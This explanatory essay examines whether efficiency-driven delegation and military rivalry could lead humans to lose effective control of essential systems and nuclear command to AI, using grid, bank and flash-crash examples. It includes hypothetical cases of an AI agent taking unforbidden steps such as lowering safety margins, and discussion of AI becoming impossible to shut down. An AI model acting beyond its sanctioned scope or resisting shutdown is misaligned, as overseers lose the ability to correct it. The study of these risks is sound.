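# Whether humans will hand essential and military command systems to AI, and the pressure toward automated nuclear response

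## What it means to hand a system over to AI

Delegating to a machine means letting it make, or effectively make, a decision that a person used to make. Banks delegate the approval of card payments, airlines delegate much of the flying and navies delegate parts of missile defence, usually because the machine is cheaper, faster or more accurate than a person. Artificial intelligence (AI), software that performs tasks that would otherwise require human judgement, widens the range of decisions that an institution can delegate. Some researchers fear that many small, sensible handovers could add up to a large loss of human influence over society, which they call gradual disempowerment.

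This debate combines two claims. The first is that delegating to AI for efficiency could leave it in control of systems people need to survive, without anyone having chosen that result. The second is that military rivalry makes this more likely, because a force that waits for human judgement may lose to one that doesn't, with automated nuclear response as the extreme case. Either claim could be true without the other. Hospitals and power companies might come to depend on AI even in peacetime, and armed forces might keep people in charge of nuclear weapons for fear of accidents, long after other organisations have stopped keeping people in charge of their systems.

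Both claims also depend on what counts as handing a system over. The usual terms, such as "control", "oversight" and "a human in the loop", are vague enough that two people can agree on every fact about a machine and still disagree about whether a human controls it.

### Five steps in one decision

When a large power station fails on a cold evening, the electricity grid can no longer meet demand, and unless that changes quickly, the shortage can bring down the whole network. The remedy is load shedding, which means deliberately cutting off some customers to keep the power on for the rest. The grid operator's decision to do this has five steps.

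1. Sense: instruments measure the grid's frequency, the flow on each line and the output of each power station.
2. Assess: someone, or some program, works out whether the measurements show a brief dip or the start of a collapse.
3. Recommend: a plan names the districts to cut, and in what order, while sparing the hospitals.
4. Decide: the operator commits to a plan, or to waiting.
5. Execute: the circuit breakers open and the districts go dark.

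A machine can take over any of these steps and leave the rest to people. Remote sensors and remotely operated breakers automate the first and last steps and leave those in between to the operator. A program that proposes which districts to cut is a decision-support system, software that sorts information or recommends actions to a person who decides. The company could also automate the decision but not the execution, with software sending crews out to open switches by hand. A protective relay, a device that trips a breaker when the frequency falls below a set value, automates all five steps for one narrow kind of emergency.

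So there is no single answer to whether a machine runs the grid. The steps also depend on one another. An operator who picks one of three plans has made the decision, but the program that drew them up has already discarded every other plan, and if its assessment was wrong, all three may address a problem that does not exist. Handing over the early steps can therefore determine the fourth, even when the fourth itself has not been handed over.

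The loop terms describe how much control a person has over a system's actions. With a human in the loop, the system cannot act until a person approves. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. With the human out of the loop, nobody can approve the action or stop it in time. If the person on duty does nothing, a system with a human in the loop waits, while one with a human on the loop goes ahead.

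Whether it is safer for a system to wait for human approval or to act without it depends on which mistake would do more harm. If a grid operator faints, a system that needs her approval to disconnect customers keeps everybody connected and may lose the whole network, so engineers have good reason to like automatic relays. Most people would want a nuclear system not to launch if no human responds. That is why dead hand systems, which are meant to ensure retaliation after an attack has killed or cut off the leadership, are so contentious.

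There is little clarity among states about what "in the loop", "on the loop" or "human control" mean, according to *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* (Su, Wan and colleagues, 2025), a report for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute. The US Department of Defense's directive on autonomous weapons calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment" instead. Defenders of that wording object that "in the loop" suggests a person steering the weapon from launch to impact, which is close to impossible. The objection is reasonable, but it no longer applies if the term describes a decision rather than a weapon. When a person launches a missile that picks its own target in flight, a human is in the loop for the launch but not for the choice of target.

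### Authority on paper and control in practice

A person has formal authority over a decision if the rules entitle them to make it, and effective control if they can in practice understand, refuse, change or reverse it. The two usually go together, so people rarely distinguish them, but a person can keep formal authority while losing effective control.

Suppose the grid company buys a better planning program. It reads several thousand measurements and produces a plan in two seconds, and the operator has thirty seconds to accept it. At first she checks the plans against her own, and the program's are nearly always as good or better. Ten years later, she is still responsible under the rulebook, and the program still cannot open a breaker until she presses the button. But the colleagues who could draw up a plan by hand have retired. Her screens show the program's summary instead of the raw measurements,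 and to refuse a plan she must trust her own guess over a program whose record she cannot fault. She has been in the loop the whole time, but all she can do in her thirty seconds is delay things.

The example is invented, and how often real operators end up in her position is an empirical question, but it shows why official assurances need careful reading. US Strategic Command, which is in charge of American nuclear forces, stated in 2025 that AI "will remain subordinate to the authority and accountability vested in humans" (quoted in Mishra and Reiner, *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications*, 2025). The grid company could truthfully say the same about its own system. Strategic Command also promised to keep a human in the loop for all actions critical to "informing" the president's decision as well as executing it. That promise extends to the sensing and assessing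 steps, where humans tend to lose control gradually. But according to Su and colleagues, no state has fully specified which actions are critical.

The most detailed official account of what effective control requires comes from talks on autonomous weapons outside the nuclear field. A 2024 United Nations report, summarised by Su and colleagues, lists what states think human operators need: enough information about the weapon and its surroundings, room to exercise judgement, and the power to limit the weapon's tasks, targets, duration, area and scale of use, to change its objectives, and to interrupt it or switch it off. Naming the responsible officer in a rule does not provide any of these.

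Control theory, the mathematics of steering machines and other changing systems, has two terms that help describe this situation. *On Controllability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2020) uses both. A system is controllable if some signal can move it into any state it is capable of, and observable if someone outside can work out its internal state from its outputs. The grid operator has kept a little controllability, since she can still refuse, but has lost most of her observability. Her ability to refuse is of little use if she cannot tell when to use it. Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), described this condition sixty years earlier in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960). He compared it to ataxia, an illness in which the patient's muscles work but he cannot sense where his limbs are, so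 he cannot stand up.

Using a machine that acts too fast for people to intervene does not always mean losing control. Nobody can veto a protective relay as it trips, but engineers chose the value at which it trips, and they can test the relay and change that value later. They have given up control of each individual act but kept control of the policy behind it, which matters more for most purposes. The worry is about systems where people have lost both, so that they can neither judge a particular decision nor change or remove the system without unacceptable consequences.

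Most systems will fall somewhere between full human control and full delegation to AI. Yampolskiy illustrates the range with a passenger who tells a self-driving car to stop. Under explicit control, the car stops immediately, even in the middle of the highway. Under implicit control, it pulls over at the first safe spot. Under aligned control, it guesses that the passenger wants a restroom and drives to the next rest stop. Under delegated control, it stops at a gym without waiting for an order, because it has concluded that the passenger needs exercise. At least through aligned control, each version serves the passenger better than the last but leaves the passenger less choice. Delegation involves roughly the same trade-off everywhere. Yampolskiy concludes that nobody can have both complete safety and complete control. However, his argument requires certainty, and one of his proofs relies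 on the paradox of ordering a machine to disobey. A grid company would accept much less than certainty, so even if his conclusion holds, it does not settle whether people can keep enough control of the systems they depend on.

### Which systems, and what kind of machine

The systems at issue here are those whose failure threatens survival: power, water, food supply, medicine and payments, along with those that command armed force. The danger differs between the two groups. Power and water have to keep running, so people may come to depend on the AI that runs them and find that they cannot safely switch it off. An AI that controls weapons could cause a catastrophe simply by acting, and a missile strike cannot be undone.

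Nuclear command, control and communications, or NC3, is the set of sensors, links, procedures and people through which a state orders the use of nuclear weapons or withholds it. States define it differently. In China, as Su and colleagues explain, the term refers mainly to the software and applications of technical command systems, while the American definition covers the infrastructure for situational awareness, planning, decision making, force direction and force management, which is nearly everything from sensing to executing. Every state's NC3 has to warn leaders of an attack in time and let them carry out their plans. India has published part of its arrangement, in which an executive council supplies inputs and only a political council can authorise use. "AI in NC3" can therefore mean anything from a program that predicts when a radar part will wear out to one that advises a president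 on launch on warning (firing after detecting an attack but before it lands).

It also matters what sort of software does the work, because rules, machine learning and language-model agents go wrong in different ways.

Rule-based automation follows instructions that people wrote in advance, so the same input always produces the same output. Mishra and Reiner note that nuclear planners have historically preferred systems whose reasoning is transparent, predictable and verifiable. Missile early-warning systems use rules of this kind to identify a launch and its trajectory, then pass the result to human operators for validation. A rule fails in cases its writers did not foresee. For example, a grid rule that cuts power to district four first will do so even when the district houses an emergency hospital. Because the rule makes the same mistake every time, an engineer can find it.

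In machine learning, a program extracts a pattern from examples instead of following rules written by developers. This works far better than written rules on messy data such as images and radio signals, but people struggle to explain how the system reached a given output, which is known as the black box problem. A demand forecast trained on ten mild winters may be badly wrong in a harsh one without showing any sign of trouble. Such systems often need retraining when conditions change, and there have been so few nuclear crises that a nuclear system would have little to train on. Wiener pointed out in 1960 that gaining enough experience of real nuclear war to program a machine properly would probably wipe out humanity first.

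Language-model agents are newer. A large language model is a machine-learning system trained on enormous quantities of text that can produce text in reply. An agent is such a model with access to tools and permission to carry out a task over many steps. Mishra and Reiner describe AI as moving from narrow, task-specific programs toward agents that plan and execute complex workflows by themselves. An agent is as opaque as other machine-learning systems, and it may also take steps that nobody thought to forbid. If the grid company tells one to keep the frequency stable at the lowest cost, it might postpone maintenance, lower a safety margin or ask a factory to shut down. An agent is also harder to check than a forecast, because the operator has to reconstruct a whole course of action, possibly after it is over, instead of judging a single number.

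Writers often use "AI" to cover rules, narrow tools and agents alike. In that broad sense, Mishra and Reiner are right that automation and AI have been part of nuclear weapons systems for decades. But most of that history involves rules and narrow tools, so we can learn little from it about agents.

### Early statements of the worry

Wiener gave his warning in a lecture in Chicago in December 1959, and *Science* published it the following May. He disputed the belief that nothing comes out of a machine except what people put in, so that people can always step in and change its course. He granted that humans may eventually be able to understand any machine they build. But even a machine no cleverer than its owner could finish its task before anyone understands what it is doing. Criticism would then come too late to matter, and so "our effective control of our machines may be nullified" by human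 slowness alone.

Wiener's evidence was thin by present standards. He pointed to programs that learned to play checkers and could beat their programmer after 10 to 20 hours of practice. But the programmer could still turn the machine off, so the example shows a loss of foresight more than a loss of control. His argument about objectives was stronger. He thought it quite likely that learning machines would one day program "the pushing of the button in a new push-button war". They would have to train on war games, and if the rules for winning differed from what the country actually wanted, the machine might win on points at the cost of national survival. This kind of failure can also happen slowly. In his other example, the owner of a bottle factory set to maximise output goes bankrupt because he learns six months too late that he should have stopped production.

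Wiener also saw that one party can hold authority while another has control. He gave the example of a learned Greek slave who legally belonged to a less intelligent Roman but must often have directed his master's actions.

The best-known statement of the drift into dependence, which Yampolskiy quotes at length and attributes by name, was written by Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, whose bombs killed three people and injured 23. It comes from his manifesto against industrial society, which The Washington Post (1995) printed on 19 September of that year. Kaczynski predicted that people would "drift into a position of such dependence on the machines" that they would have no practical choice but to accept the machines' decisions. He did not predict that humanity would surrender power or that machines would seize it. In his account, people hand over more decisions because the results are better,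 and society grows more complicated until nobody can make the necessary decisions intelligently. The machines are then "in effective control", and "turning them off would amount to suicide". Later in the manifesto, as reproduced in The Washington Post's *Unabomber Special Report*, he remarked that each side in a conflict wants technological power over its adversary and that rivalry between nations shows this clearly, which is an early form of the military claim.

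The passage reached computer scientists mainly through other people. The inventor Ray Kurzweil reprinted it in *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, naming its author only on the next page. Bill Joy, then chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, found it there and discussed it in *Why the future doesn't need us* (Joy, 2000). One of Kaczynski's bombs had gravely injured a friend of Joy's. Joy called Kaczynski's acts murderous and criminally insane, but wrote that he saw some merit in the reasoning of this one passage. That seems the right way to treat it, because the argument's soundness depends on its premises, and its author's crimes are not evidence for or against them.

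Some of those premises are weak. Kaczynski assumed machines that do everything better than people, but his argument does not need machines that capable, and nobody has built them. He also considered only two cases, one in which machines decide without oversight and one in which humans keep control, which he expected a tiny elite to hold. The grid operator fits neither case, because she oversees every decision but controls hardly any. People may well accept each handover because it brings better results, but this does not show that they will keep accepting handovers past the point where they could still turn back. Kaczynski's conclusion depends on that step, and his only argument for it was the growing complexity of society.

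## How delegation for efficiency adds up to loss of control

Researchers since Kaczynski have proposed that people might keep handing over decisions past the point of safety even if no one is foolish. Each handover can be reasonable when its benefits are weighed against its drawbacks, while making the next one look better and a return to human control harder.

### From advice to dependence

At a hypothetical bank, 200 reviewers check 20,000 unusual card payments a day, about 100 each, and decide whether to release or block them.

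The bank buys a program that puts a fraud score beside each payment to advise the reviewers. They read the score along with the customer's history and decide for themselves. They catch more fraud than before, and the bank has given up no control.

Then, to save time, the bank makes the program's recommendation the default. The screen preselects it and asks anyone who disagrees to type a reason. Reviewers can blame the program for accepting a bad recommendation but not for overriding a good one, so they need to feel quite sure before they object. After a few months, the bank can show that its reviewers agree with the program 97% of the time.

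Because of that figure, managers decide that people should handle only the exceptions. The program now settles every payment it scores with high confidence and sends the other 600 to reviewers. This is often a good use of their limited attention. But because the program selects the exceptions, reviewers never see the payments it gets wrong with high confidence.

The bank does not need 200 people to review 600 payments, so it keeps 12. The reviewers' skills may also fade, because new reviewers used to learn on the easy cases, all of which the program now handles.

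Meanwhile, other businesses have come to depend on the program's speed. Shops ship goods as soon as a payment clears, and suppliers carry a day's stock instead of a month's because the money arrives in seconds. Each check costs so little that the bank now checks 400,000 payments a day, which would take 4,000 reviewers at the old pace. The head of fraud could turn the program off this afternoon, but the disruption would be too great, because payments would stop by evening and so would the deliveries that depend on them.

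Like the grid operator, she has kept her formal authority but lost most of her effective control, though the program has gained no power of its own. In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) define control as the ability to set plausible goals and reliably achieve them. By that definition, people can lose control without an AI gaining it, and systems far less capable than the superintelligence described in most warnings can cause the loss. They add that people can lose control at some levels and keep it at others. Like the engineers who set a protective relay, the bank might give up control of individual payments and still govern its fraud policy.

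*Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) models a similar loss mathematically for one person and one adviser. It takes what the person could have achieved alone at the outset and subtracts what they can expect to achieve now, acting on the adviser's messages, with both judged by the person's original goals. If the result is positive, the adviser has disempowered them. As the adviser's influence grows, the person can achieve less through their own choices, even if their goals stay the same. A benevolent adviser reduces the loss. The decline depends on one of the model's assumptions, so the model shows that such a loss is possible but not how large or common it is.

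### The arithmetic of one handover

A manager who wants to know whether to delegate one kind of decision can use a simple test. Delegate if:

(human cost − machine cost) + loss per error × (human error rate − machine error rate) + value of time saved > 0

Suppose a reviewer costs the bank $2.00 per payment and the program costs $0.02. Reviewers get 1% of payments wrong, the program gets 2% wrong, each mistake costs $100, and the bank puts no value on time. The program saves $1.98 per payment in running costs, and its extra mistakes cost an average of $1.00 per payment (1% of $100). The bank should therefore delegate, because it gains $0.98 per payment even though the program makes twice as many mistakes. On 20,000 payments a day, it gains $19,600 and makes 200 more mistakes.

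If a mistake cost more than $198, the bank would do better with human reviewers than with the machine. This is one reason to expect handovers to begin with small, frequent decisions.

However, the inputs change once the bank acts on the answer. After ten years with hardly any reviewers, someone able to do the job might cost $5.00 per payment and get 4% wrong for lack of practice. The test then gives $4.98 + $2.00 = $6.98 in the program's favour. A careful manager who reruns the test every year will find the case for the program stronger each time, even if the program hasn't improved, because human review has become more expensive and less accurate. The decline can even begin before the handover, because firms stop training staff for a task and individuals stop learning it when they expect a machine to take it over. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), the best-known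 academic statement of the worry, calls this anticipatory disinvestment.

The test also leaves out the harm of being unable to reverse the decision, which falls mostly on others. Suppose there are 50 banks like this one. While they all employ reviewers, a bank whose program fails can borrow reviewers from the others. Each bank that lets its reviewers go makes a breakdown harder to recover from, and say this costs every bank the equivalent of 5 cents per decision. A bank that delegates saves 98 cents and bears 5 cents of the harm it causes, so it comes out 93 cents ahead. Once all 50 have delegated, each still saves 98 cents but bears 50 × 5 cents, or $2.50. Every bank is then $1.52 per decision worse off than if none had delegated, even though each one passed the test.

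If the shared cost were 1 cent instead of 5, the total would be 50 cents and the banks would have been right to delegate. So the same reasoning can support a conclusion for or against delegation, depending on the shared cost, which is far harder to measure than wages or error rates.

### Why a cautious organisation may lose

If all 50 banks would be better off keeping their reviewers, they could agree to keep them. But each would then be tempted to cheat, because a bank that delegates while the others keep their reviewers gains 93 cents per payment and can use it to lower its fees. The banks that kept their promise would lose customers.

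Kulveit and colleagues add reasons why the pressure to delegate may be greater with AI than with earlier machines. A good reviewer takes years to train, while a firm can copy a program for the price of the computing power. Employers must also pay people minimum wages and social security contributions and meet safety standards, and few equivalent rules apply to AI. They conclude that those who resist will "eventually be displaced by those who do not".

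Firms with higher costs can survive for decades if customers like them or have nowhere else to go. Governments can also impose the same cost on every competitor. Regulators already require all banks to hold more capital than many would choose, and a rule that every bank keep enough reviewers could work the same way. Kulveit and colleagues favour such rules but expect them to be mostly stopgaps. The more a rule costs firms, the harder they will try to get round it, and countries that refuse the rule will grow richer than those that adopt it.

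That reply is stronger between countries than within one, because no regulator has authority over countries. Kulveit and colleagues quote MacInnes and colleagues, who wrote of states under competition that "what is effective becomes mandatory whether or not it is good for people". Armed forces are the obvious place to look for this.

### From one bank to a whole society

A bank that cannot operate without its software has a business problem. The argument that such dependence could lead to humanity losing its influence needs several more premises, which Kulveit and colleagues set out in order.

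"Gradual Disempowerment" argues that economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well today, though nothing guarantees that they will continue to. People influence these systems deliberately when they vote, strike or choose what to buy, and also without trying, because the systems depend on them. In the United States, consumer spending makes up around 70% of national output, and pay for labour has stayed near 60% of it for over a century. States need taxpayers, and even a dictator needs police officers, who may refuse an order. The paper argues that this unplanned influence matters more than the deliberate kind, and that people overlook it because they have never seen a society without it.

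One piece of evidence for this premise comes close to a natural experiment. Governments that live off oil or other outside income depend less on their citizens' taxes, and they tend to grow more independent of their citizens. Norway is one exception. It was already a democracy when it found oil and has stayed one, which suggests that institutions built beforehand can survive the loss of the dependence that helped create them.

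The next premise is that both kinds of steering weaken as AI replaces people in these roles. A union has little leverage if the employer can run the plant without its members, and a government that taxes AI profits has less reason to educate its citizens. A period of prosperity would not disprove this, because in a simplified model that Kulveit and colleagues present, wages rise for a while as automation spreads, then collapse before machines can do every task.

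In an interview with Wiblin, David Duvenaud, who co-wrote the paper, used history to answer the objection that people could own the machines and live off the profits. He said that English aristocrats owned all the land and had all the political connections, yet largely missed out on the new wealth of the Industrial Revolution, and that kings went from absolute power to being figureheads. These examples show that formal ownership can outlast influence. But Parliament's supporters beheaded Charles I and James II fled the country, so kings did not lose power through a quiet drift. The people who gained at their expense were also people, which makes the examples weak evidence about machines that want nothing for themselves.

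Kulveit and colleagues also argue that AI would act on bad incentives more effectively than people do. An industry that harms society may struggle today to hire talented people with scruples, but it could rent capable AI workers instead. Regulators and campaigners could rent them too, so this premise holds only if harmful industries gain more from AI than the groups trying to restrain them.

Kulveit and colleagues then argue that healthy systems may not correct unhealthy ones. A rich industry can use its money to change both laws and public attitudes, as tobacco companies did for decades. Attempts to help can also turn an economic problem into a political one. If AI takes people's wages and the state supports them instead, they come to depend on a state that no longer depends on their taxes. The paper calls the links between these systems agnostic to human values, meaning that they transmit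 good and bad influence alike. If so, the links cannot by themselves explain why things would get worse, since voters who still hold power could use them to protect their economic position. The decline has to come from the incentives to adopt AI, so this premise is only as strong as the argument about competition.

The loss of control could be relative or absolute. In relative disempowerment, people stay comfortable, perhaps richer than ever, but direct less and less of what happens. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to meet basic needs because AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy, or because markets stop supplying what they need. A very rich economy could prevent this by feeding everyone for a tiny share of its output, but someone with power would have to choose to pay for it, and the argument is that people might no longer make that choice. Andrew Critch, an AI researcher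 quoted by Kulveit and colleagues, estimates a 50% chance that humanity gradually cedes control to human-level AI in a way that ends in extinction, with most of that risk between 2030 and 2040. This is one person's estimate and can't be derived from the argument above.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) gives a shorter version under the heading "Erosion of Control". Dan Hendrycks is an AI safety researcher, Eric Schmidt used to run Google and Alexandr Wang then ran the data company Scale AI. In their account, managers who refuse to rely on AI fall behind those who do. Once AI sets the pace of business, others need more AI to keep up, and it moves from writing emails to running departments and supply chains. Eventually society cannot remove AI from its infrastructure and markets without risking collapse, and people have lost the skills to take over again. Armed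 forces cannot give it up either, because an army without it would lose. Through many small, apparently sensible decisions, effective control passes to the AIs.

The passage argues from plausibility and offers no measurements. Its comparison with the power grid, which nobody can shut off without immense harm, does not fully support the argument. Everyone depends on the grid, but people still decide what it does. Dependence becomes a loss of control only when the thing people depend on also makes the decisions. The report is, however, a good example of the pressure it describes. It tells governments that AI-enabled weapons, and careful integration of AI into command and control, are increasingly essential for military strength. Its authors see that this could lead to a loss of control, but they still recommend it because they expect rivals to do the same.

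### Would it matter if the machines were loyal?

*Thoughts on gradual disempowerment* raises what may be the main disagreement in this debate. It holds that the convincing versions of the argument rely on either misaligned AI (AI that does not do what people want) or power concentrating among a few humans. If AI systems faithfully served the people they worked for, those people could ask them for honest advice about where things were heading and have them act on it.

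Kulveit and colleagues reply that society can drift away from what people want even if each system follows its instructions perfectly. In the bank example, the program can do exactly what the bank asks, cutting fraud at low cost, and the 50 banks still end up worse off. A loyal adviser might well warn the head of fraud about this, but an honest one would also have to tell her that if her bank alone holds back, it will lose customers to the other 49. Loyal AI would help a lot with ignorance but much less with competition, unless it also made agreements easier to negotiate and check, which it might.

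Accounting for human power changes the prediction but doesn't make it much more comforting. If a dozen executives hold the off switches for everything, most people have lost control, even though humanity has not handed it to AI.

Krook (2025) gives a more philosophical reply in *When Autonomy Breaks*, arguing that people would lose their autonomy even to an AI that truly acted in humanity's best interests. Once the AI decides better than they do, choosing for themselves only brings worse results, so they stop choosing and lose the ability. He compares this to a conservatorship, in which a guardian makes decisions for someone judged unable to make their own. His argument assumes that nothing can compensate for lost autonomy, which many people will reject, since they happily let surgeons and pilots decide things for them. The comparison is more useful than that assumption because it points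 to a missing safeguard, since a court can review and end a conservatorship but humanity as a whole would have no court to appeal to.

### What slows the process down

Institutions are often slow to adopt AI, even when it works. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, coding assistants spread widely among software developers within one to four years of release. But medical systems that match human diagnosis in research often need three to five more years for approval, integration and training before they are widely used.

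Fear of blame is one reason decision makers avoid AI. An interviewee in *Why Do Decision Makers (Not) Use AI?* (2025) said judges may avoid AI tools because a wrong decision could become a "political liability" if they later run for office. Other interviewees complained that the tools fit badly into their work. *Making Sense of AI Limitations* (2025) describes a project that collapsed because the parties could not agree who would be liable if the algorithm failed. One of the study's interviewees said AI was hardly used for really important decisions.

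This is good evidence against a rapid handover of everything, but weaker evidence against a gradual one. Participants in *Why Do Decision Makers (Not) Use AI?* were more optimistic about AI where little was at stake and it clearly lightened their workload, and the invented bank began with tasks of that kind. Doctors also take a legal risk by following AI while it is new, but if most hospitals come to rely on it, they may instead be sued for wrongly overriding it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* predicts that deployment will speed up if organisations see real gains in productivity and competitive advantage.

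A delay could still prove valuable, because it gives regulators time to notice problems while the old staff are still around.

### Whether people could take the decisions back

One objection is that people have always delegated. Patients trust doctors and shareholders trust managers, and both can dismiss the agent and hire another. In a discussion of gradual disempowerment, David Manheim made a related objection, saying he doubts that the loss of control is new or mainly due to AI. He argued that companies already ignore laws, that a few people already hold much of the power, and that even a clear majority in a liberal democracy cannot reliably get a particular company to switch off a particular data centre. David Krueger, who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment* with David Duvenaud, largely agreed that the problem continues older trends, but said Duvenaud would stress the change that comes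 once humans are redundant.

The comparison with ordinary delegation fails here. Shareholders can dismiss a manager because other people can do her job. In the last stage of the bank's story, the bank can still replace its program with a competitor's, and that may be enough to keep suppliers honest. But it cannot replace the program with people, so it cannot do without one.

Owners or officials may not switch a system off even when they see that they should. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), which applies a method from safety engineering, describes controllers who know they need to act but hold back because their revenue depends on the system, essential services would stop, or powerful investors object. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes a more extreme process in which institutions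 come to treat human deliberation as an expensive delay and remove it, and people lose the capacity to decide and then can no longer contest what the machines do. The early steps are plausible, but the further claim that nobody could ever reverse the loss needs its own argument, because people can relearn skills.

*The many paths to permanent disempowerment even with shutdownable AIs* (GideonF, 2025), an interim draft published to invite criticism, tries to supply one. It assumes that researchers know how to build even powerful AI that shuts down when asked and doesn't scheme, and describes eight paths by which the loss could still become permanent. Some are choices. For example, people might give AI systems a legal right not to be switched off, perhaps because they believe the systems can suffer, and a constitution might make that right very hard to repeal. The paths closest to the bank's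 story come from the system as a whole. Switching the AI off may cost too much. An organisation that ever uses its veto may lose to those that never do, so that the veto remains formally but goes unused. The people with access to the off switches may also never manage to act together, because each would gain by letting the others switch off first and taking their business.

Someone can accept these paths and still doubt that machines will resist being turned off. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, the philosopher Thorstad (2026) argues that the existing case that people could not shut down malfunctioning AI in time to prevent an existential catastrophe needs substantial further assumptions and evidence. He may be right, and GideonF may also be right that people would hesitate to press a shutdown button that works perfectly. But Thorstad's demand for evidence also applies to GideonF's paths,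 which so far are only scenarios. Thorstad also finds that concern about shutdown has led to technical solutions that make AI systems perform much worse. If so, competition gives organisations a reason to skip them.

It is also unclear how anyone would know the point of no return was near. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking what share of major corporate decisions AI mostly makes, and how complex legislation is, as a rough sign of whether people can still understand the law. They list where any tipping point lies as an open research question. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) finds the same gap in the military case, where the idea still lacks a formal definition and people might not detect small losses of control until they had given up their authority. This makes the prediction hard to test, which is both a weakness in the prediction and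 a reason for concern.

Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) argue in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that even extensive delegation does not amount to permanent disempowerment unless people also lose every realistic means of restoring their influence, and that each step from one to the other needs its own evidence. By that standard, the invented bank has lost effective control, but not permanently. With enough money and perhaps two years, it could train new reviewers and reduce the number of payments it checks. Whether it could survive those two years would depend on its rivals, which would have strong reasons not to wait for it.

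## How far essential civilian systems are already automated

Machines have made many of the decisions in essential civilian systems for decades. Most of these machines follow fixed rules, and AI has so far been used mainly in the assessing and recommending steps. How long people could keep a system going by hand ranges from months for parts of a power grid to no time at all for a modern stock exchange.

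### Grids, markets, aircraft and hospitals

Electricity grids automate all five steps for their fastest decisions. Every few seconds, control software compares supply with demand and adjusts power stations' output. In American wholesale markets, another program recalculates the cheapest mix of power stations about every five minutes. Operators can override both programs, but not the protective relays that trigger the disconnection of equipment. In the blackout that hit Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025, according to the factual report by an expert panel of ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, the final collapse took about half a minute. Protection equipment disconnected one power station after another because the voltage was too high. Automatic load shedding also operated, but it does not correct high voltage and could not stop the collapse.

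AI has a smaller part in running the grid. It forecasts demand, wind and sunshine, and in 2025 California's grid operator announced a pilot of a generative AI program that reads outage reports for its engineers. Whether people could manage without the software depends on the equipment and staff a company has kept. When hackers cut power to about 225,000 Ukrainian customers in December 2015, crews restored it within about six hours by driving to the substations and closing the breakers by hand. The companies were still working parts of their networks manually more than two months later. They could do this because the breakers had manual controls and the crews knew how to use them.

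In financial markets, programs carry out all five steps for a large proportion of trades. Many of these programs follow fixed rules, and some investment funds also use machine learning to predict prices. Trading firms can switch their programs off, and exchanges can halt all trading, but markets could hardly go back to manual trading. In 1968, clerks still moved share certificates by hand, and about 13 million shares a day overwhelmed them. The New York Stock Exchange closed on Wednesdays for months so they could catch up. American exchanges now handle more than ten billion shares on an ordinary day.

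In aviation, an autopilot can fly most of a journey, but pilots choose its settings and can disconnect it. A collision-avoidance system senses other aircraft and recommends a climb or descent, which the pilots of most airliners fly themselves. The rules require them to follow the recommendation even if an air traffic controller orders the opposite, so in practice the system makes the decision. The software that flies airliners follows fixed rules, partly because regulators want to trace every requirement to the code that meets it.

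Pilots can fly by hand for hours, but air traffic controllers cannot handle normal traffic for long without automated flight-plan processing. On 28 August 2023, the program that processes flight plans for British controllers received a valid plan that it could not interpret because two points on the route had the same name. It shut down for safety, and the backup, which ran the same software, also shut down, all within 20 seconds. Controllers had four hours of stored plans. After that, staff had to enter plans by hand at about 60 an hour, compared with up to 400 an hour when the system was working. The disruption affected more than 700,000 passengers.

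Hospitals use machines mostly to assess and recommend. *Current Use and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Predictive Models in US Hospitals* (Nong et al., 2025) found that 65% of hospitals surveyed used predictive models, for example to flag patients likely to get worse. Doctors and nurses can ignore the flags, but many had little basis for knowing when to do so, because only 61% of the hospitals using such models had checked their accuracy on the hospital's own data. Hospitals can work on paper for a while. After a ransomware attack in May 2024, Ascension, a chain of about 140 American hospitals, took more than a month to restore its electronic records. It kept treating patients, though some hospitals diverted ambulances and staff told reporters about lost test results and medication errors.

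### The flash crash of 2010

On 6 May 2010, American share indices that were already down about 4% fell another 5 to 6% within minutes, then rebounded almost as fast. The federal market regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, reconstructed the events in *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*.

At 2:32 that afternoon, an investment company began selling futures contracts that tracked the S&P 500, an index of 500 large American companies. It had 75,000 contracts to sell, worth about $4.1 billion. Its program aimed to sell at 9% of the volume traded over the previous minute, whatever the price. The sale took about 20 minutes. An earlier sale of this size, handled partly by traders and partly by programs that took account of price, had taken the company more than five hours.

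The first buyers included high-frequency traders, firms whose programs buy and sell in fractions of a second and avoid holding much for long. By 2:41 these programs had bought more contracts than their owners wanted to hold, so they began selling, often to one another. In one 14-second stretch they traded more than 27,000 contracts, about half of the total, but their combined holdings grew by only about 200. They were passing contracts back and forth, but each trade added to the volume, and the selling program sold faster as volume rose. Each program followed its instructions, and the damage came from how they interacted, which nobody had designed or tested.

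At 2:45:28, an automatic safeguard on the Chicago Mercantile Exchange paused trading in the contract for five seconds. That gave buyers time to return, and the price began to recover.

By then the trouble had spread to individual shares. Sharp price moves had caused many firms' systems to pause automatically, and some firms withdrew from the market. Sell orders then met placeholder bids that dealers had never expected anyone to accept. Some shares in well-known companies sold for a penny, and others for $100,000. The exchanges cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at prices at least 60% away from their levels minutes earlier. Most prices had recovered by 3:00. The fall had briefly erased close to $1 trillion of market value by common estimates, but the lasting losses fell on investors who had sold at low prices just inside the 60% limit.

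The exchange disputed how much the regulators blamed the one large sale. A London trader, Navinder Sarao, later pleaded guilty to market manipulation that included orders he placed that day without intending them to be filled. How much he contributed is also disputed. Whatever the sale and Sarao's orders contributed, the programs amplified the fall faster than people could follow it.

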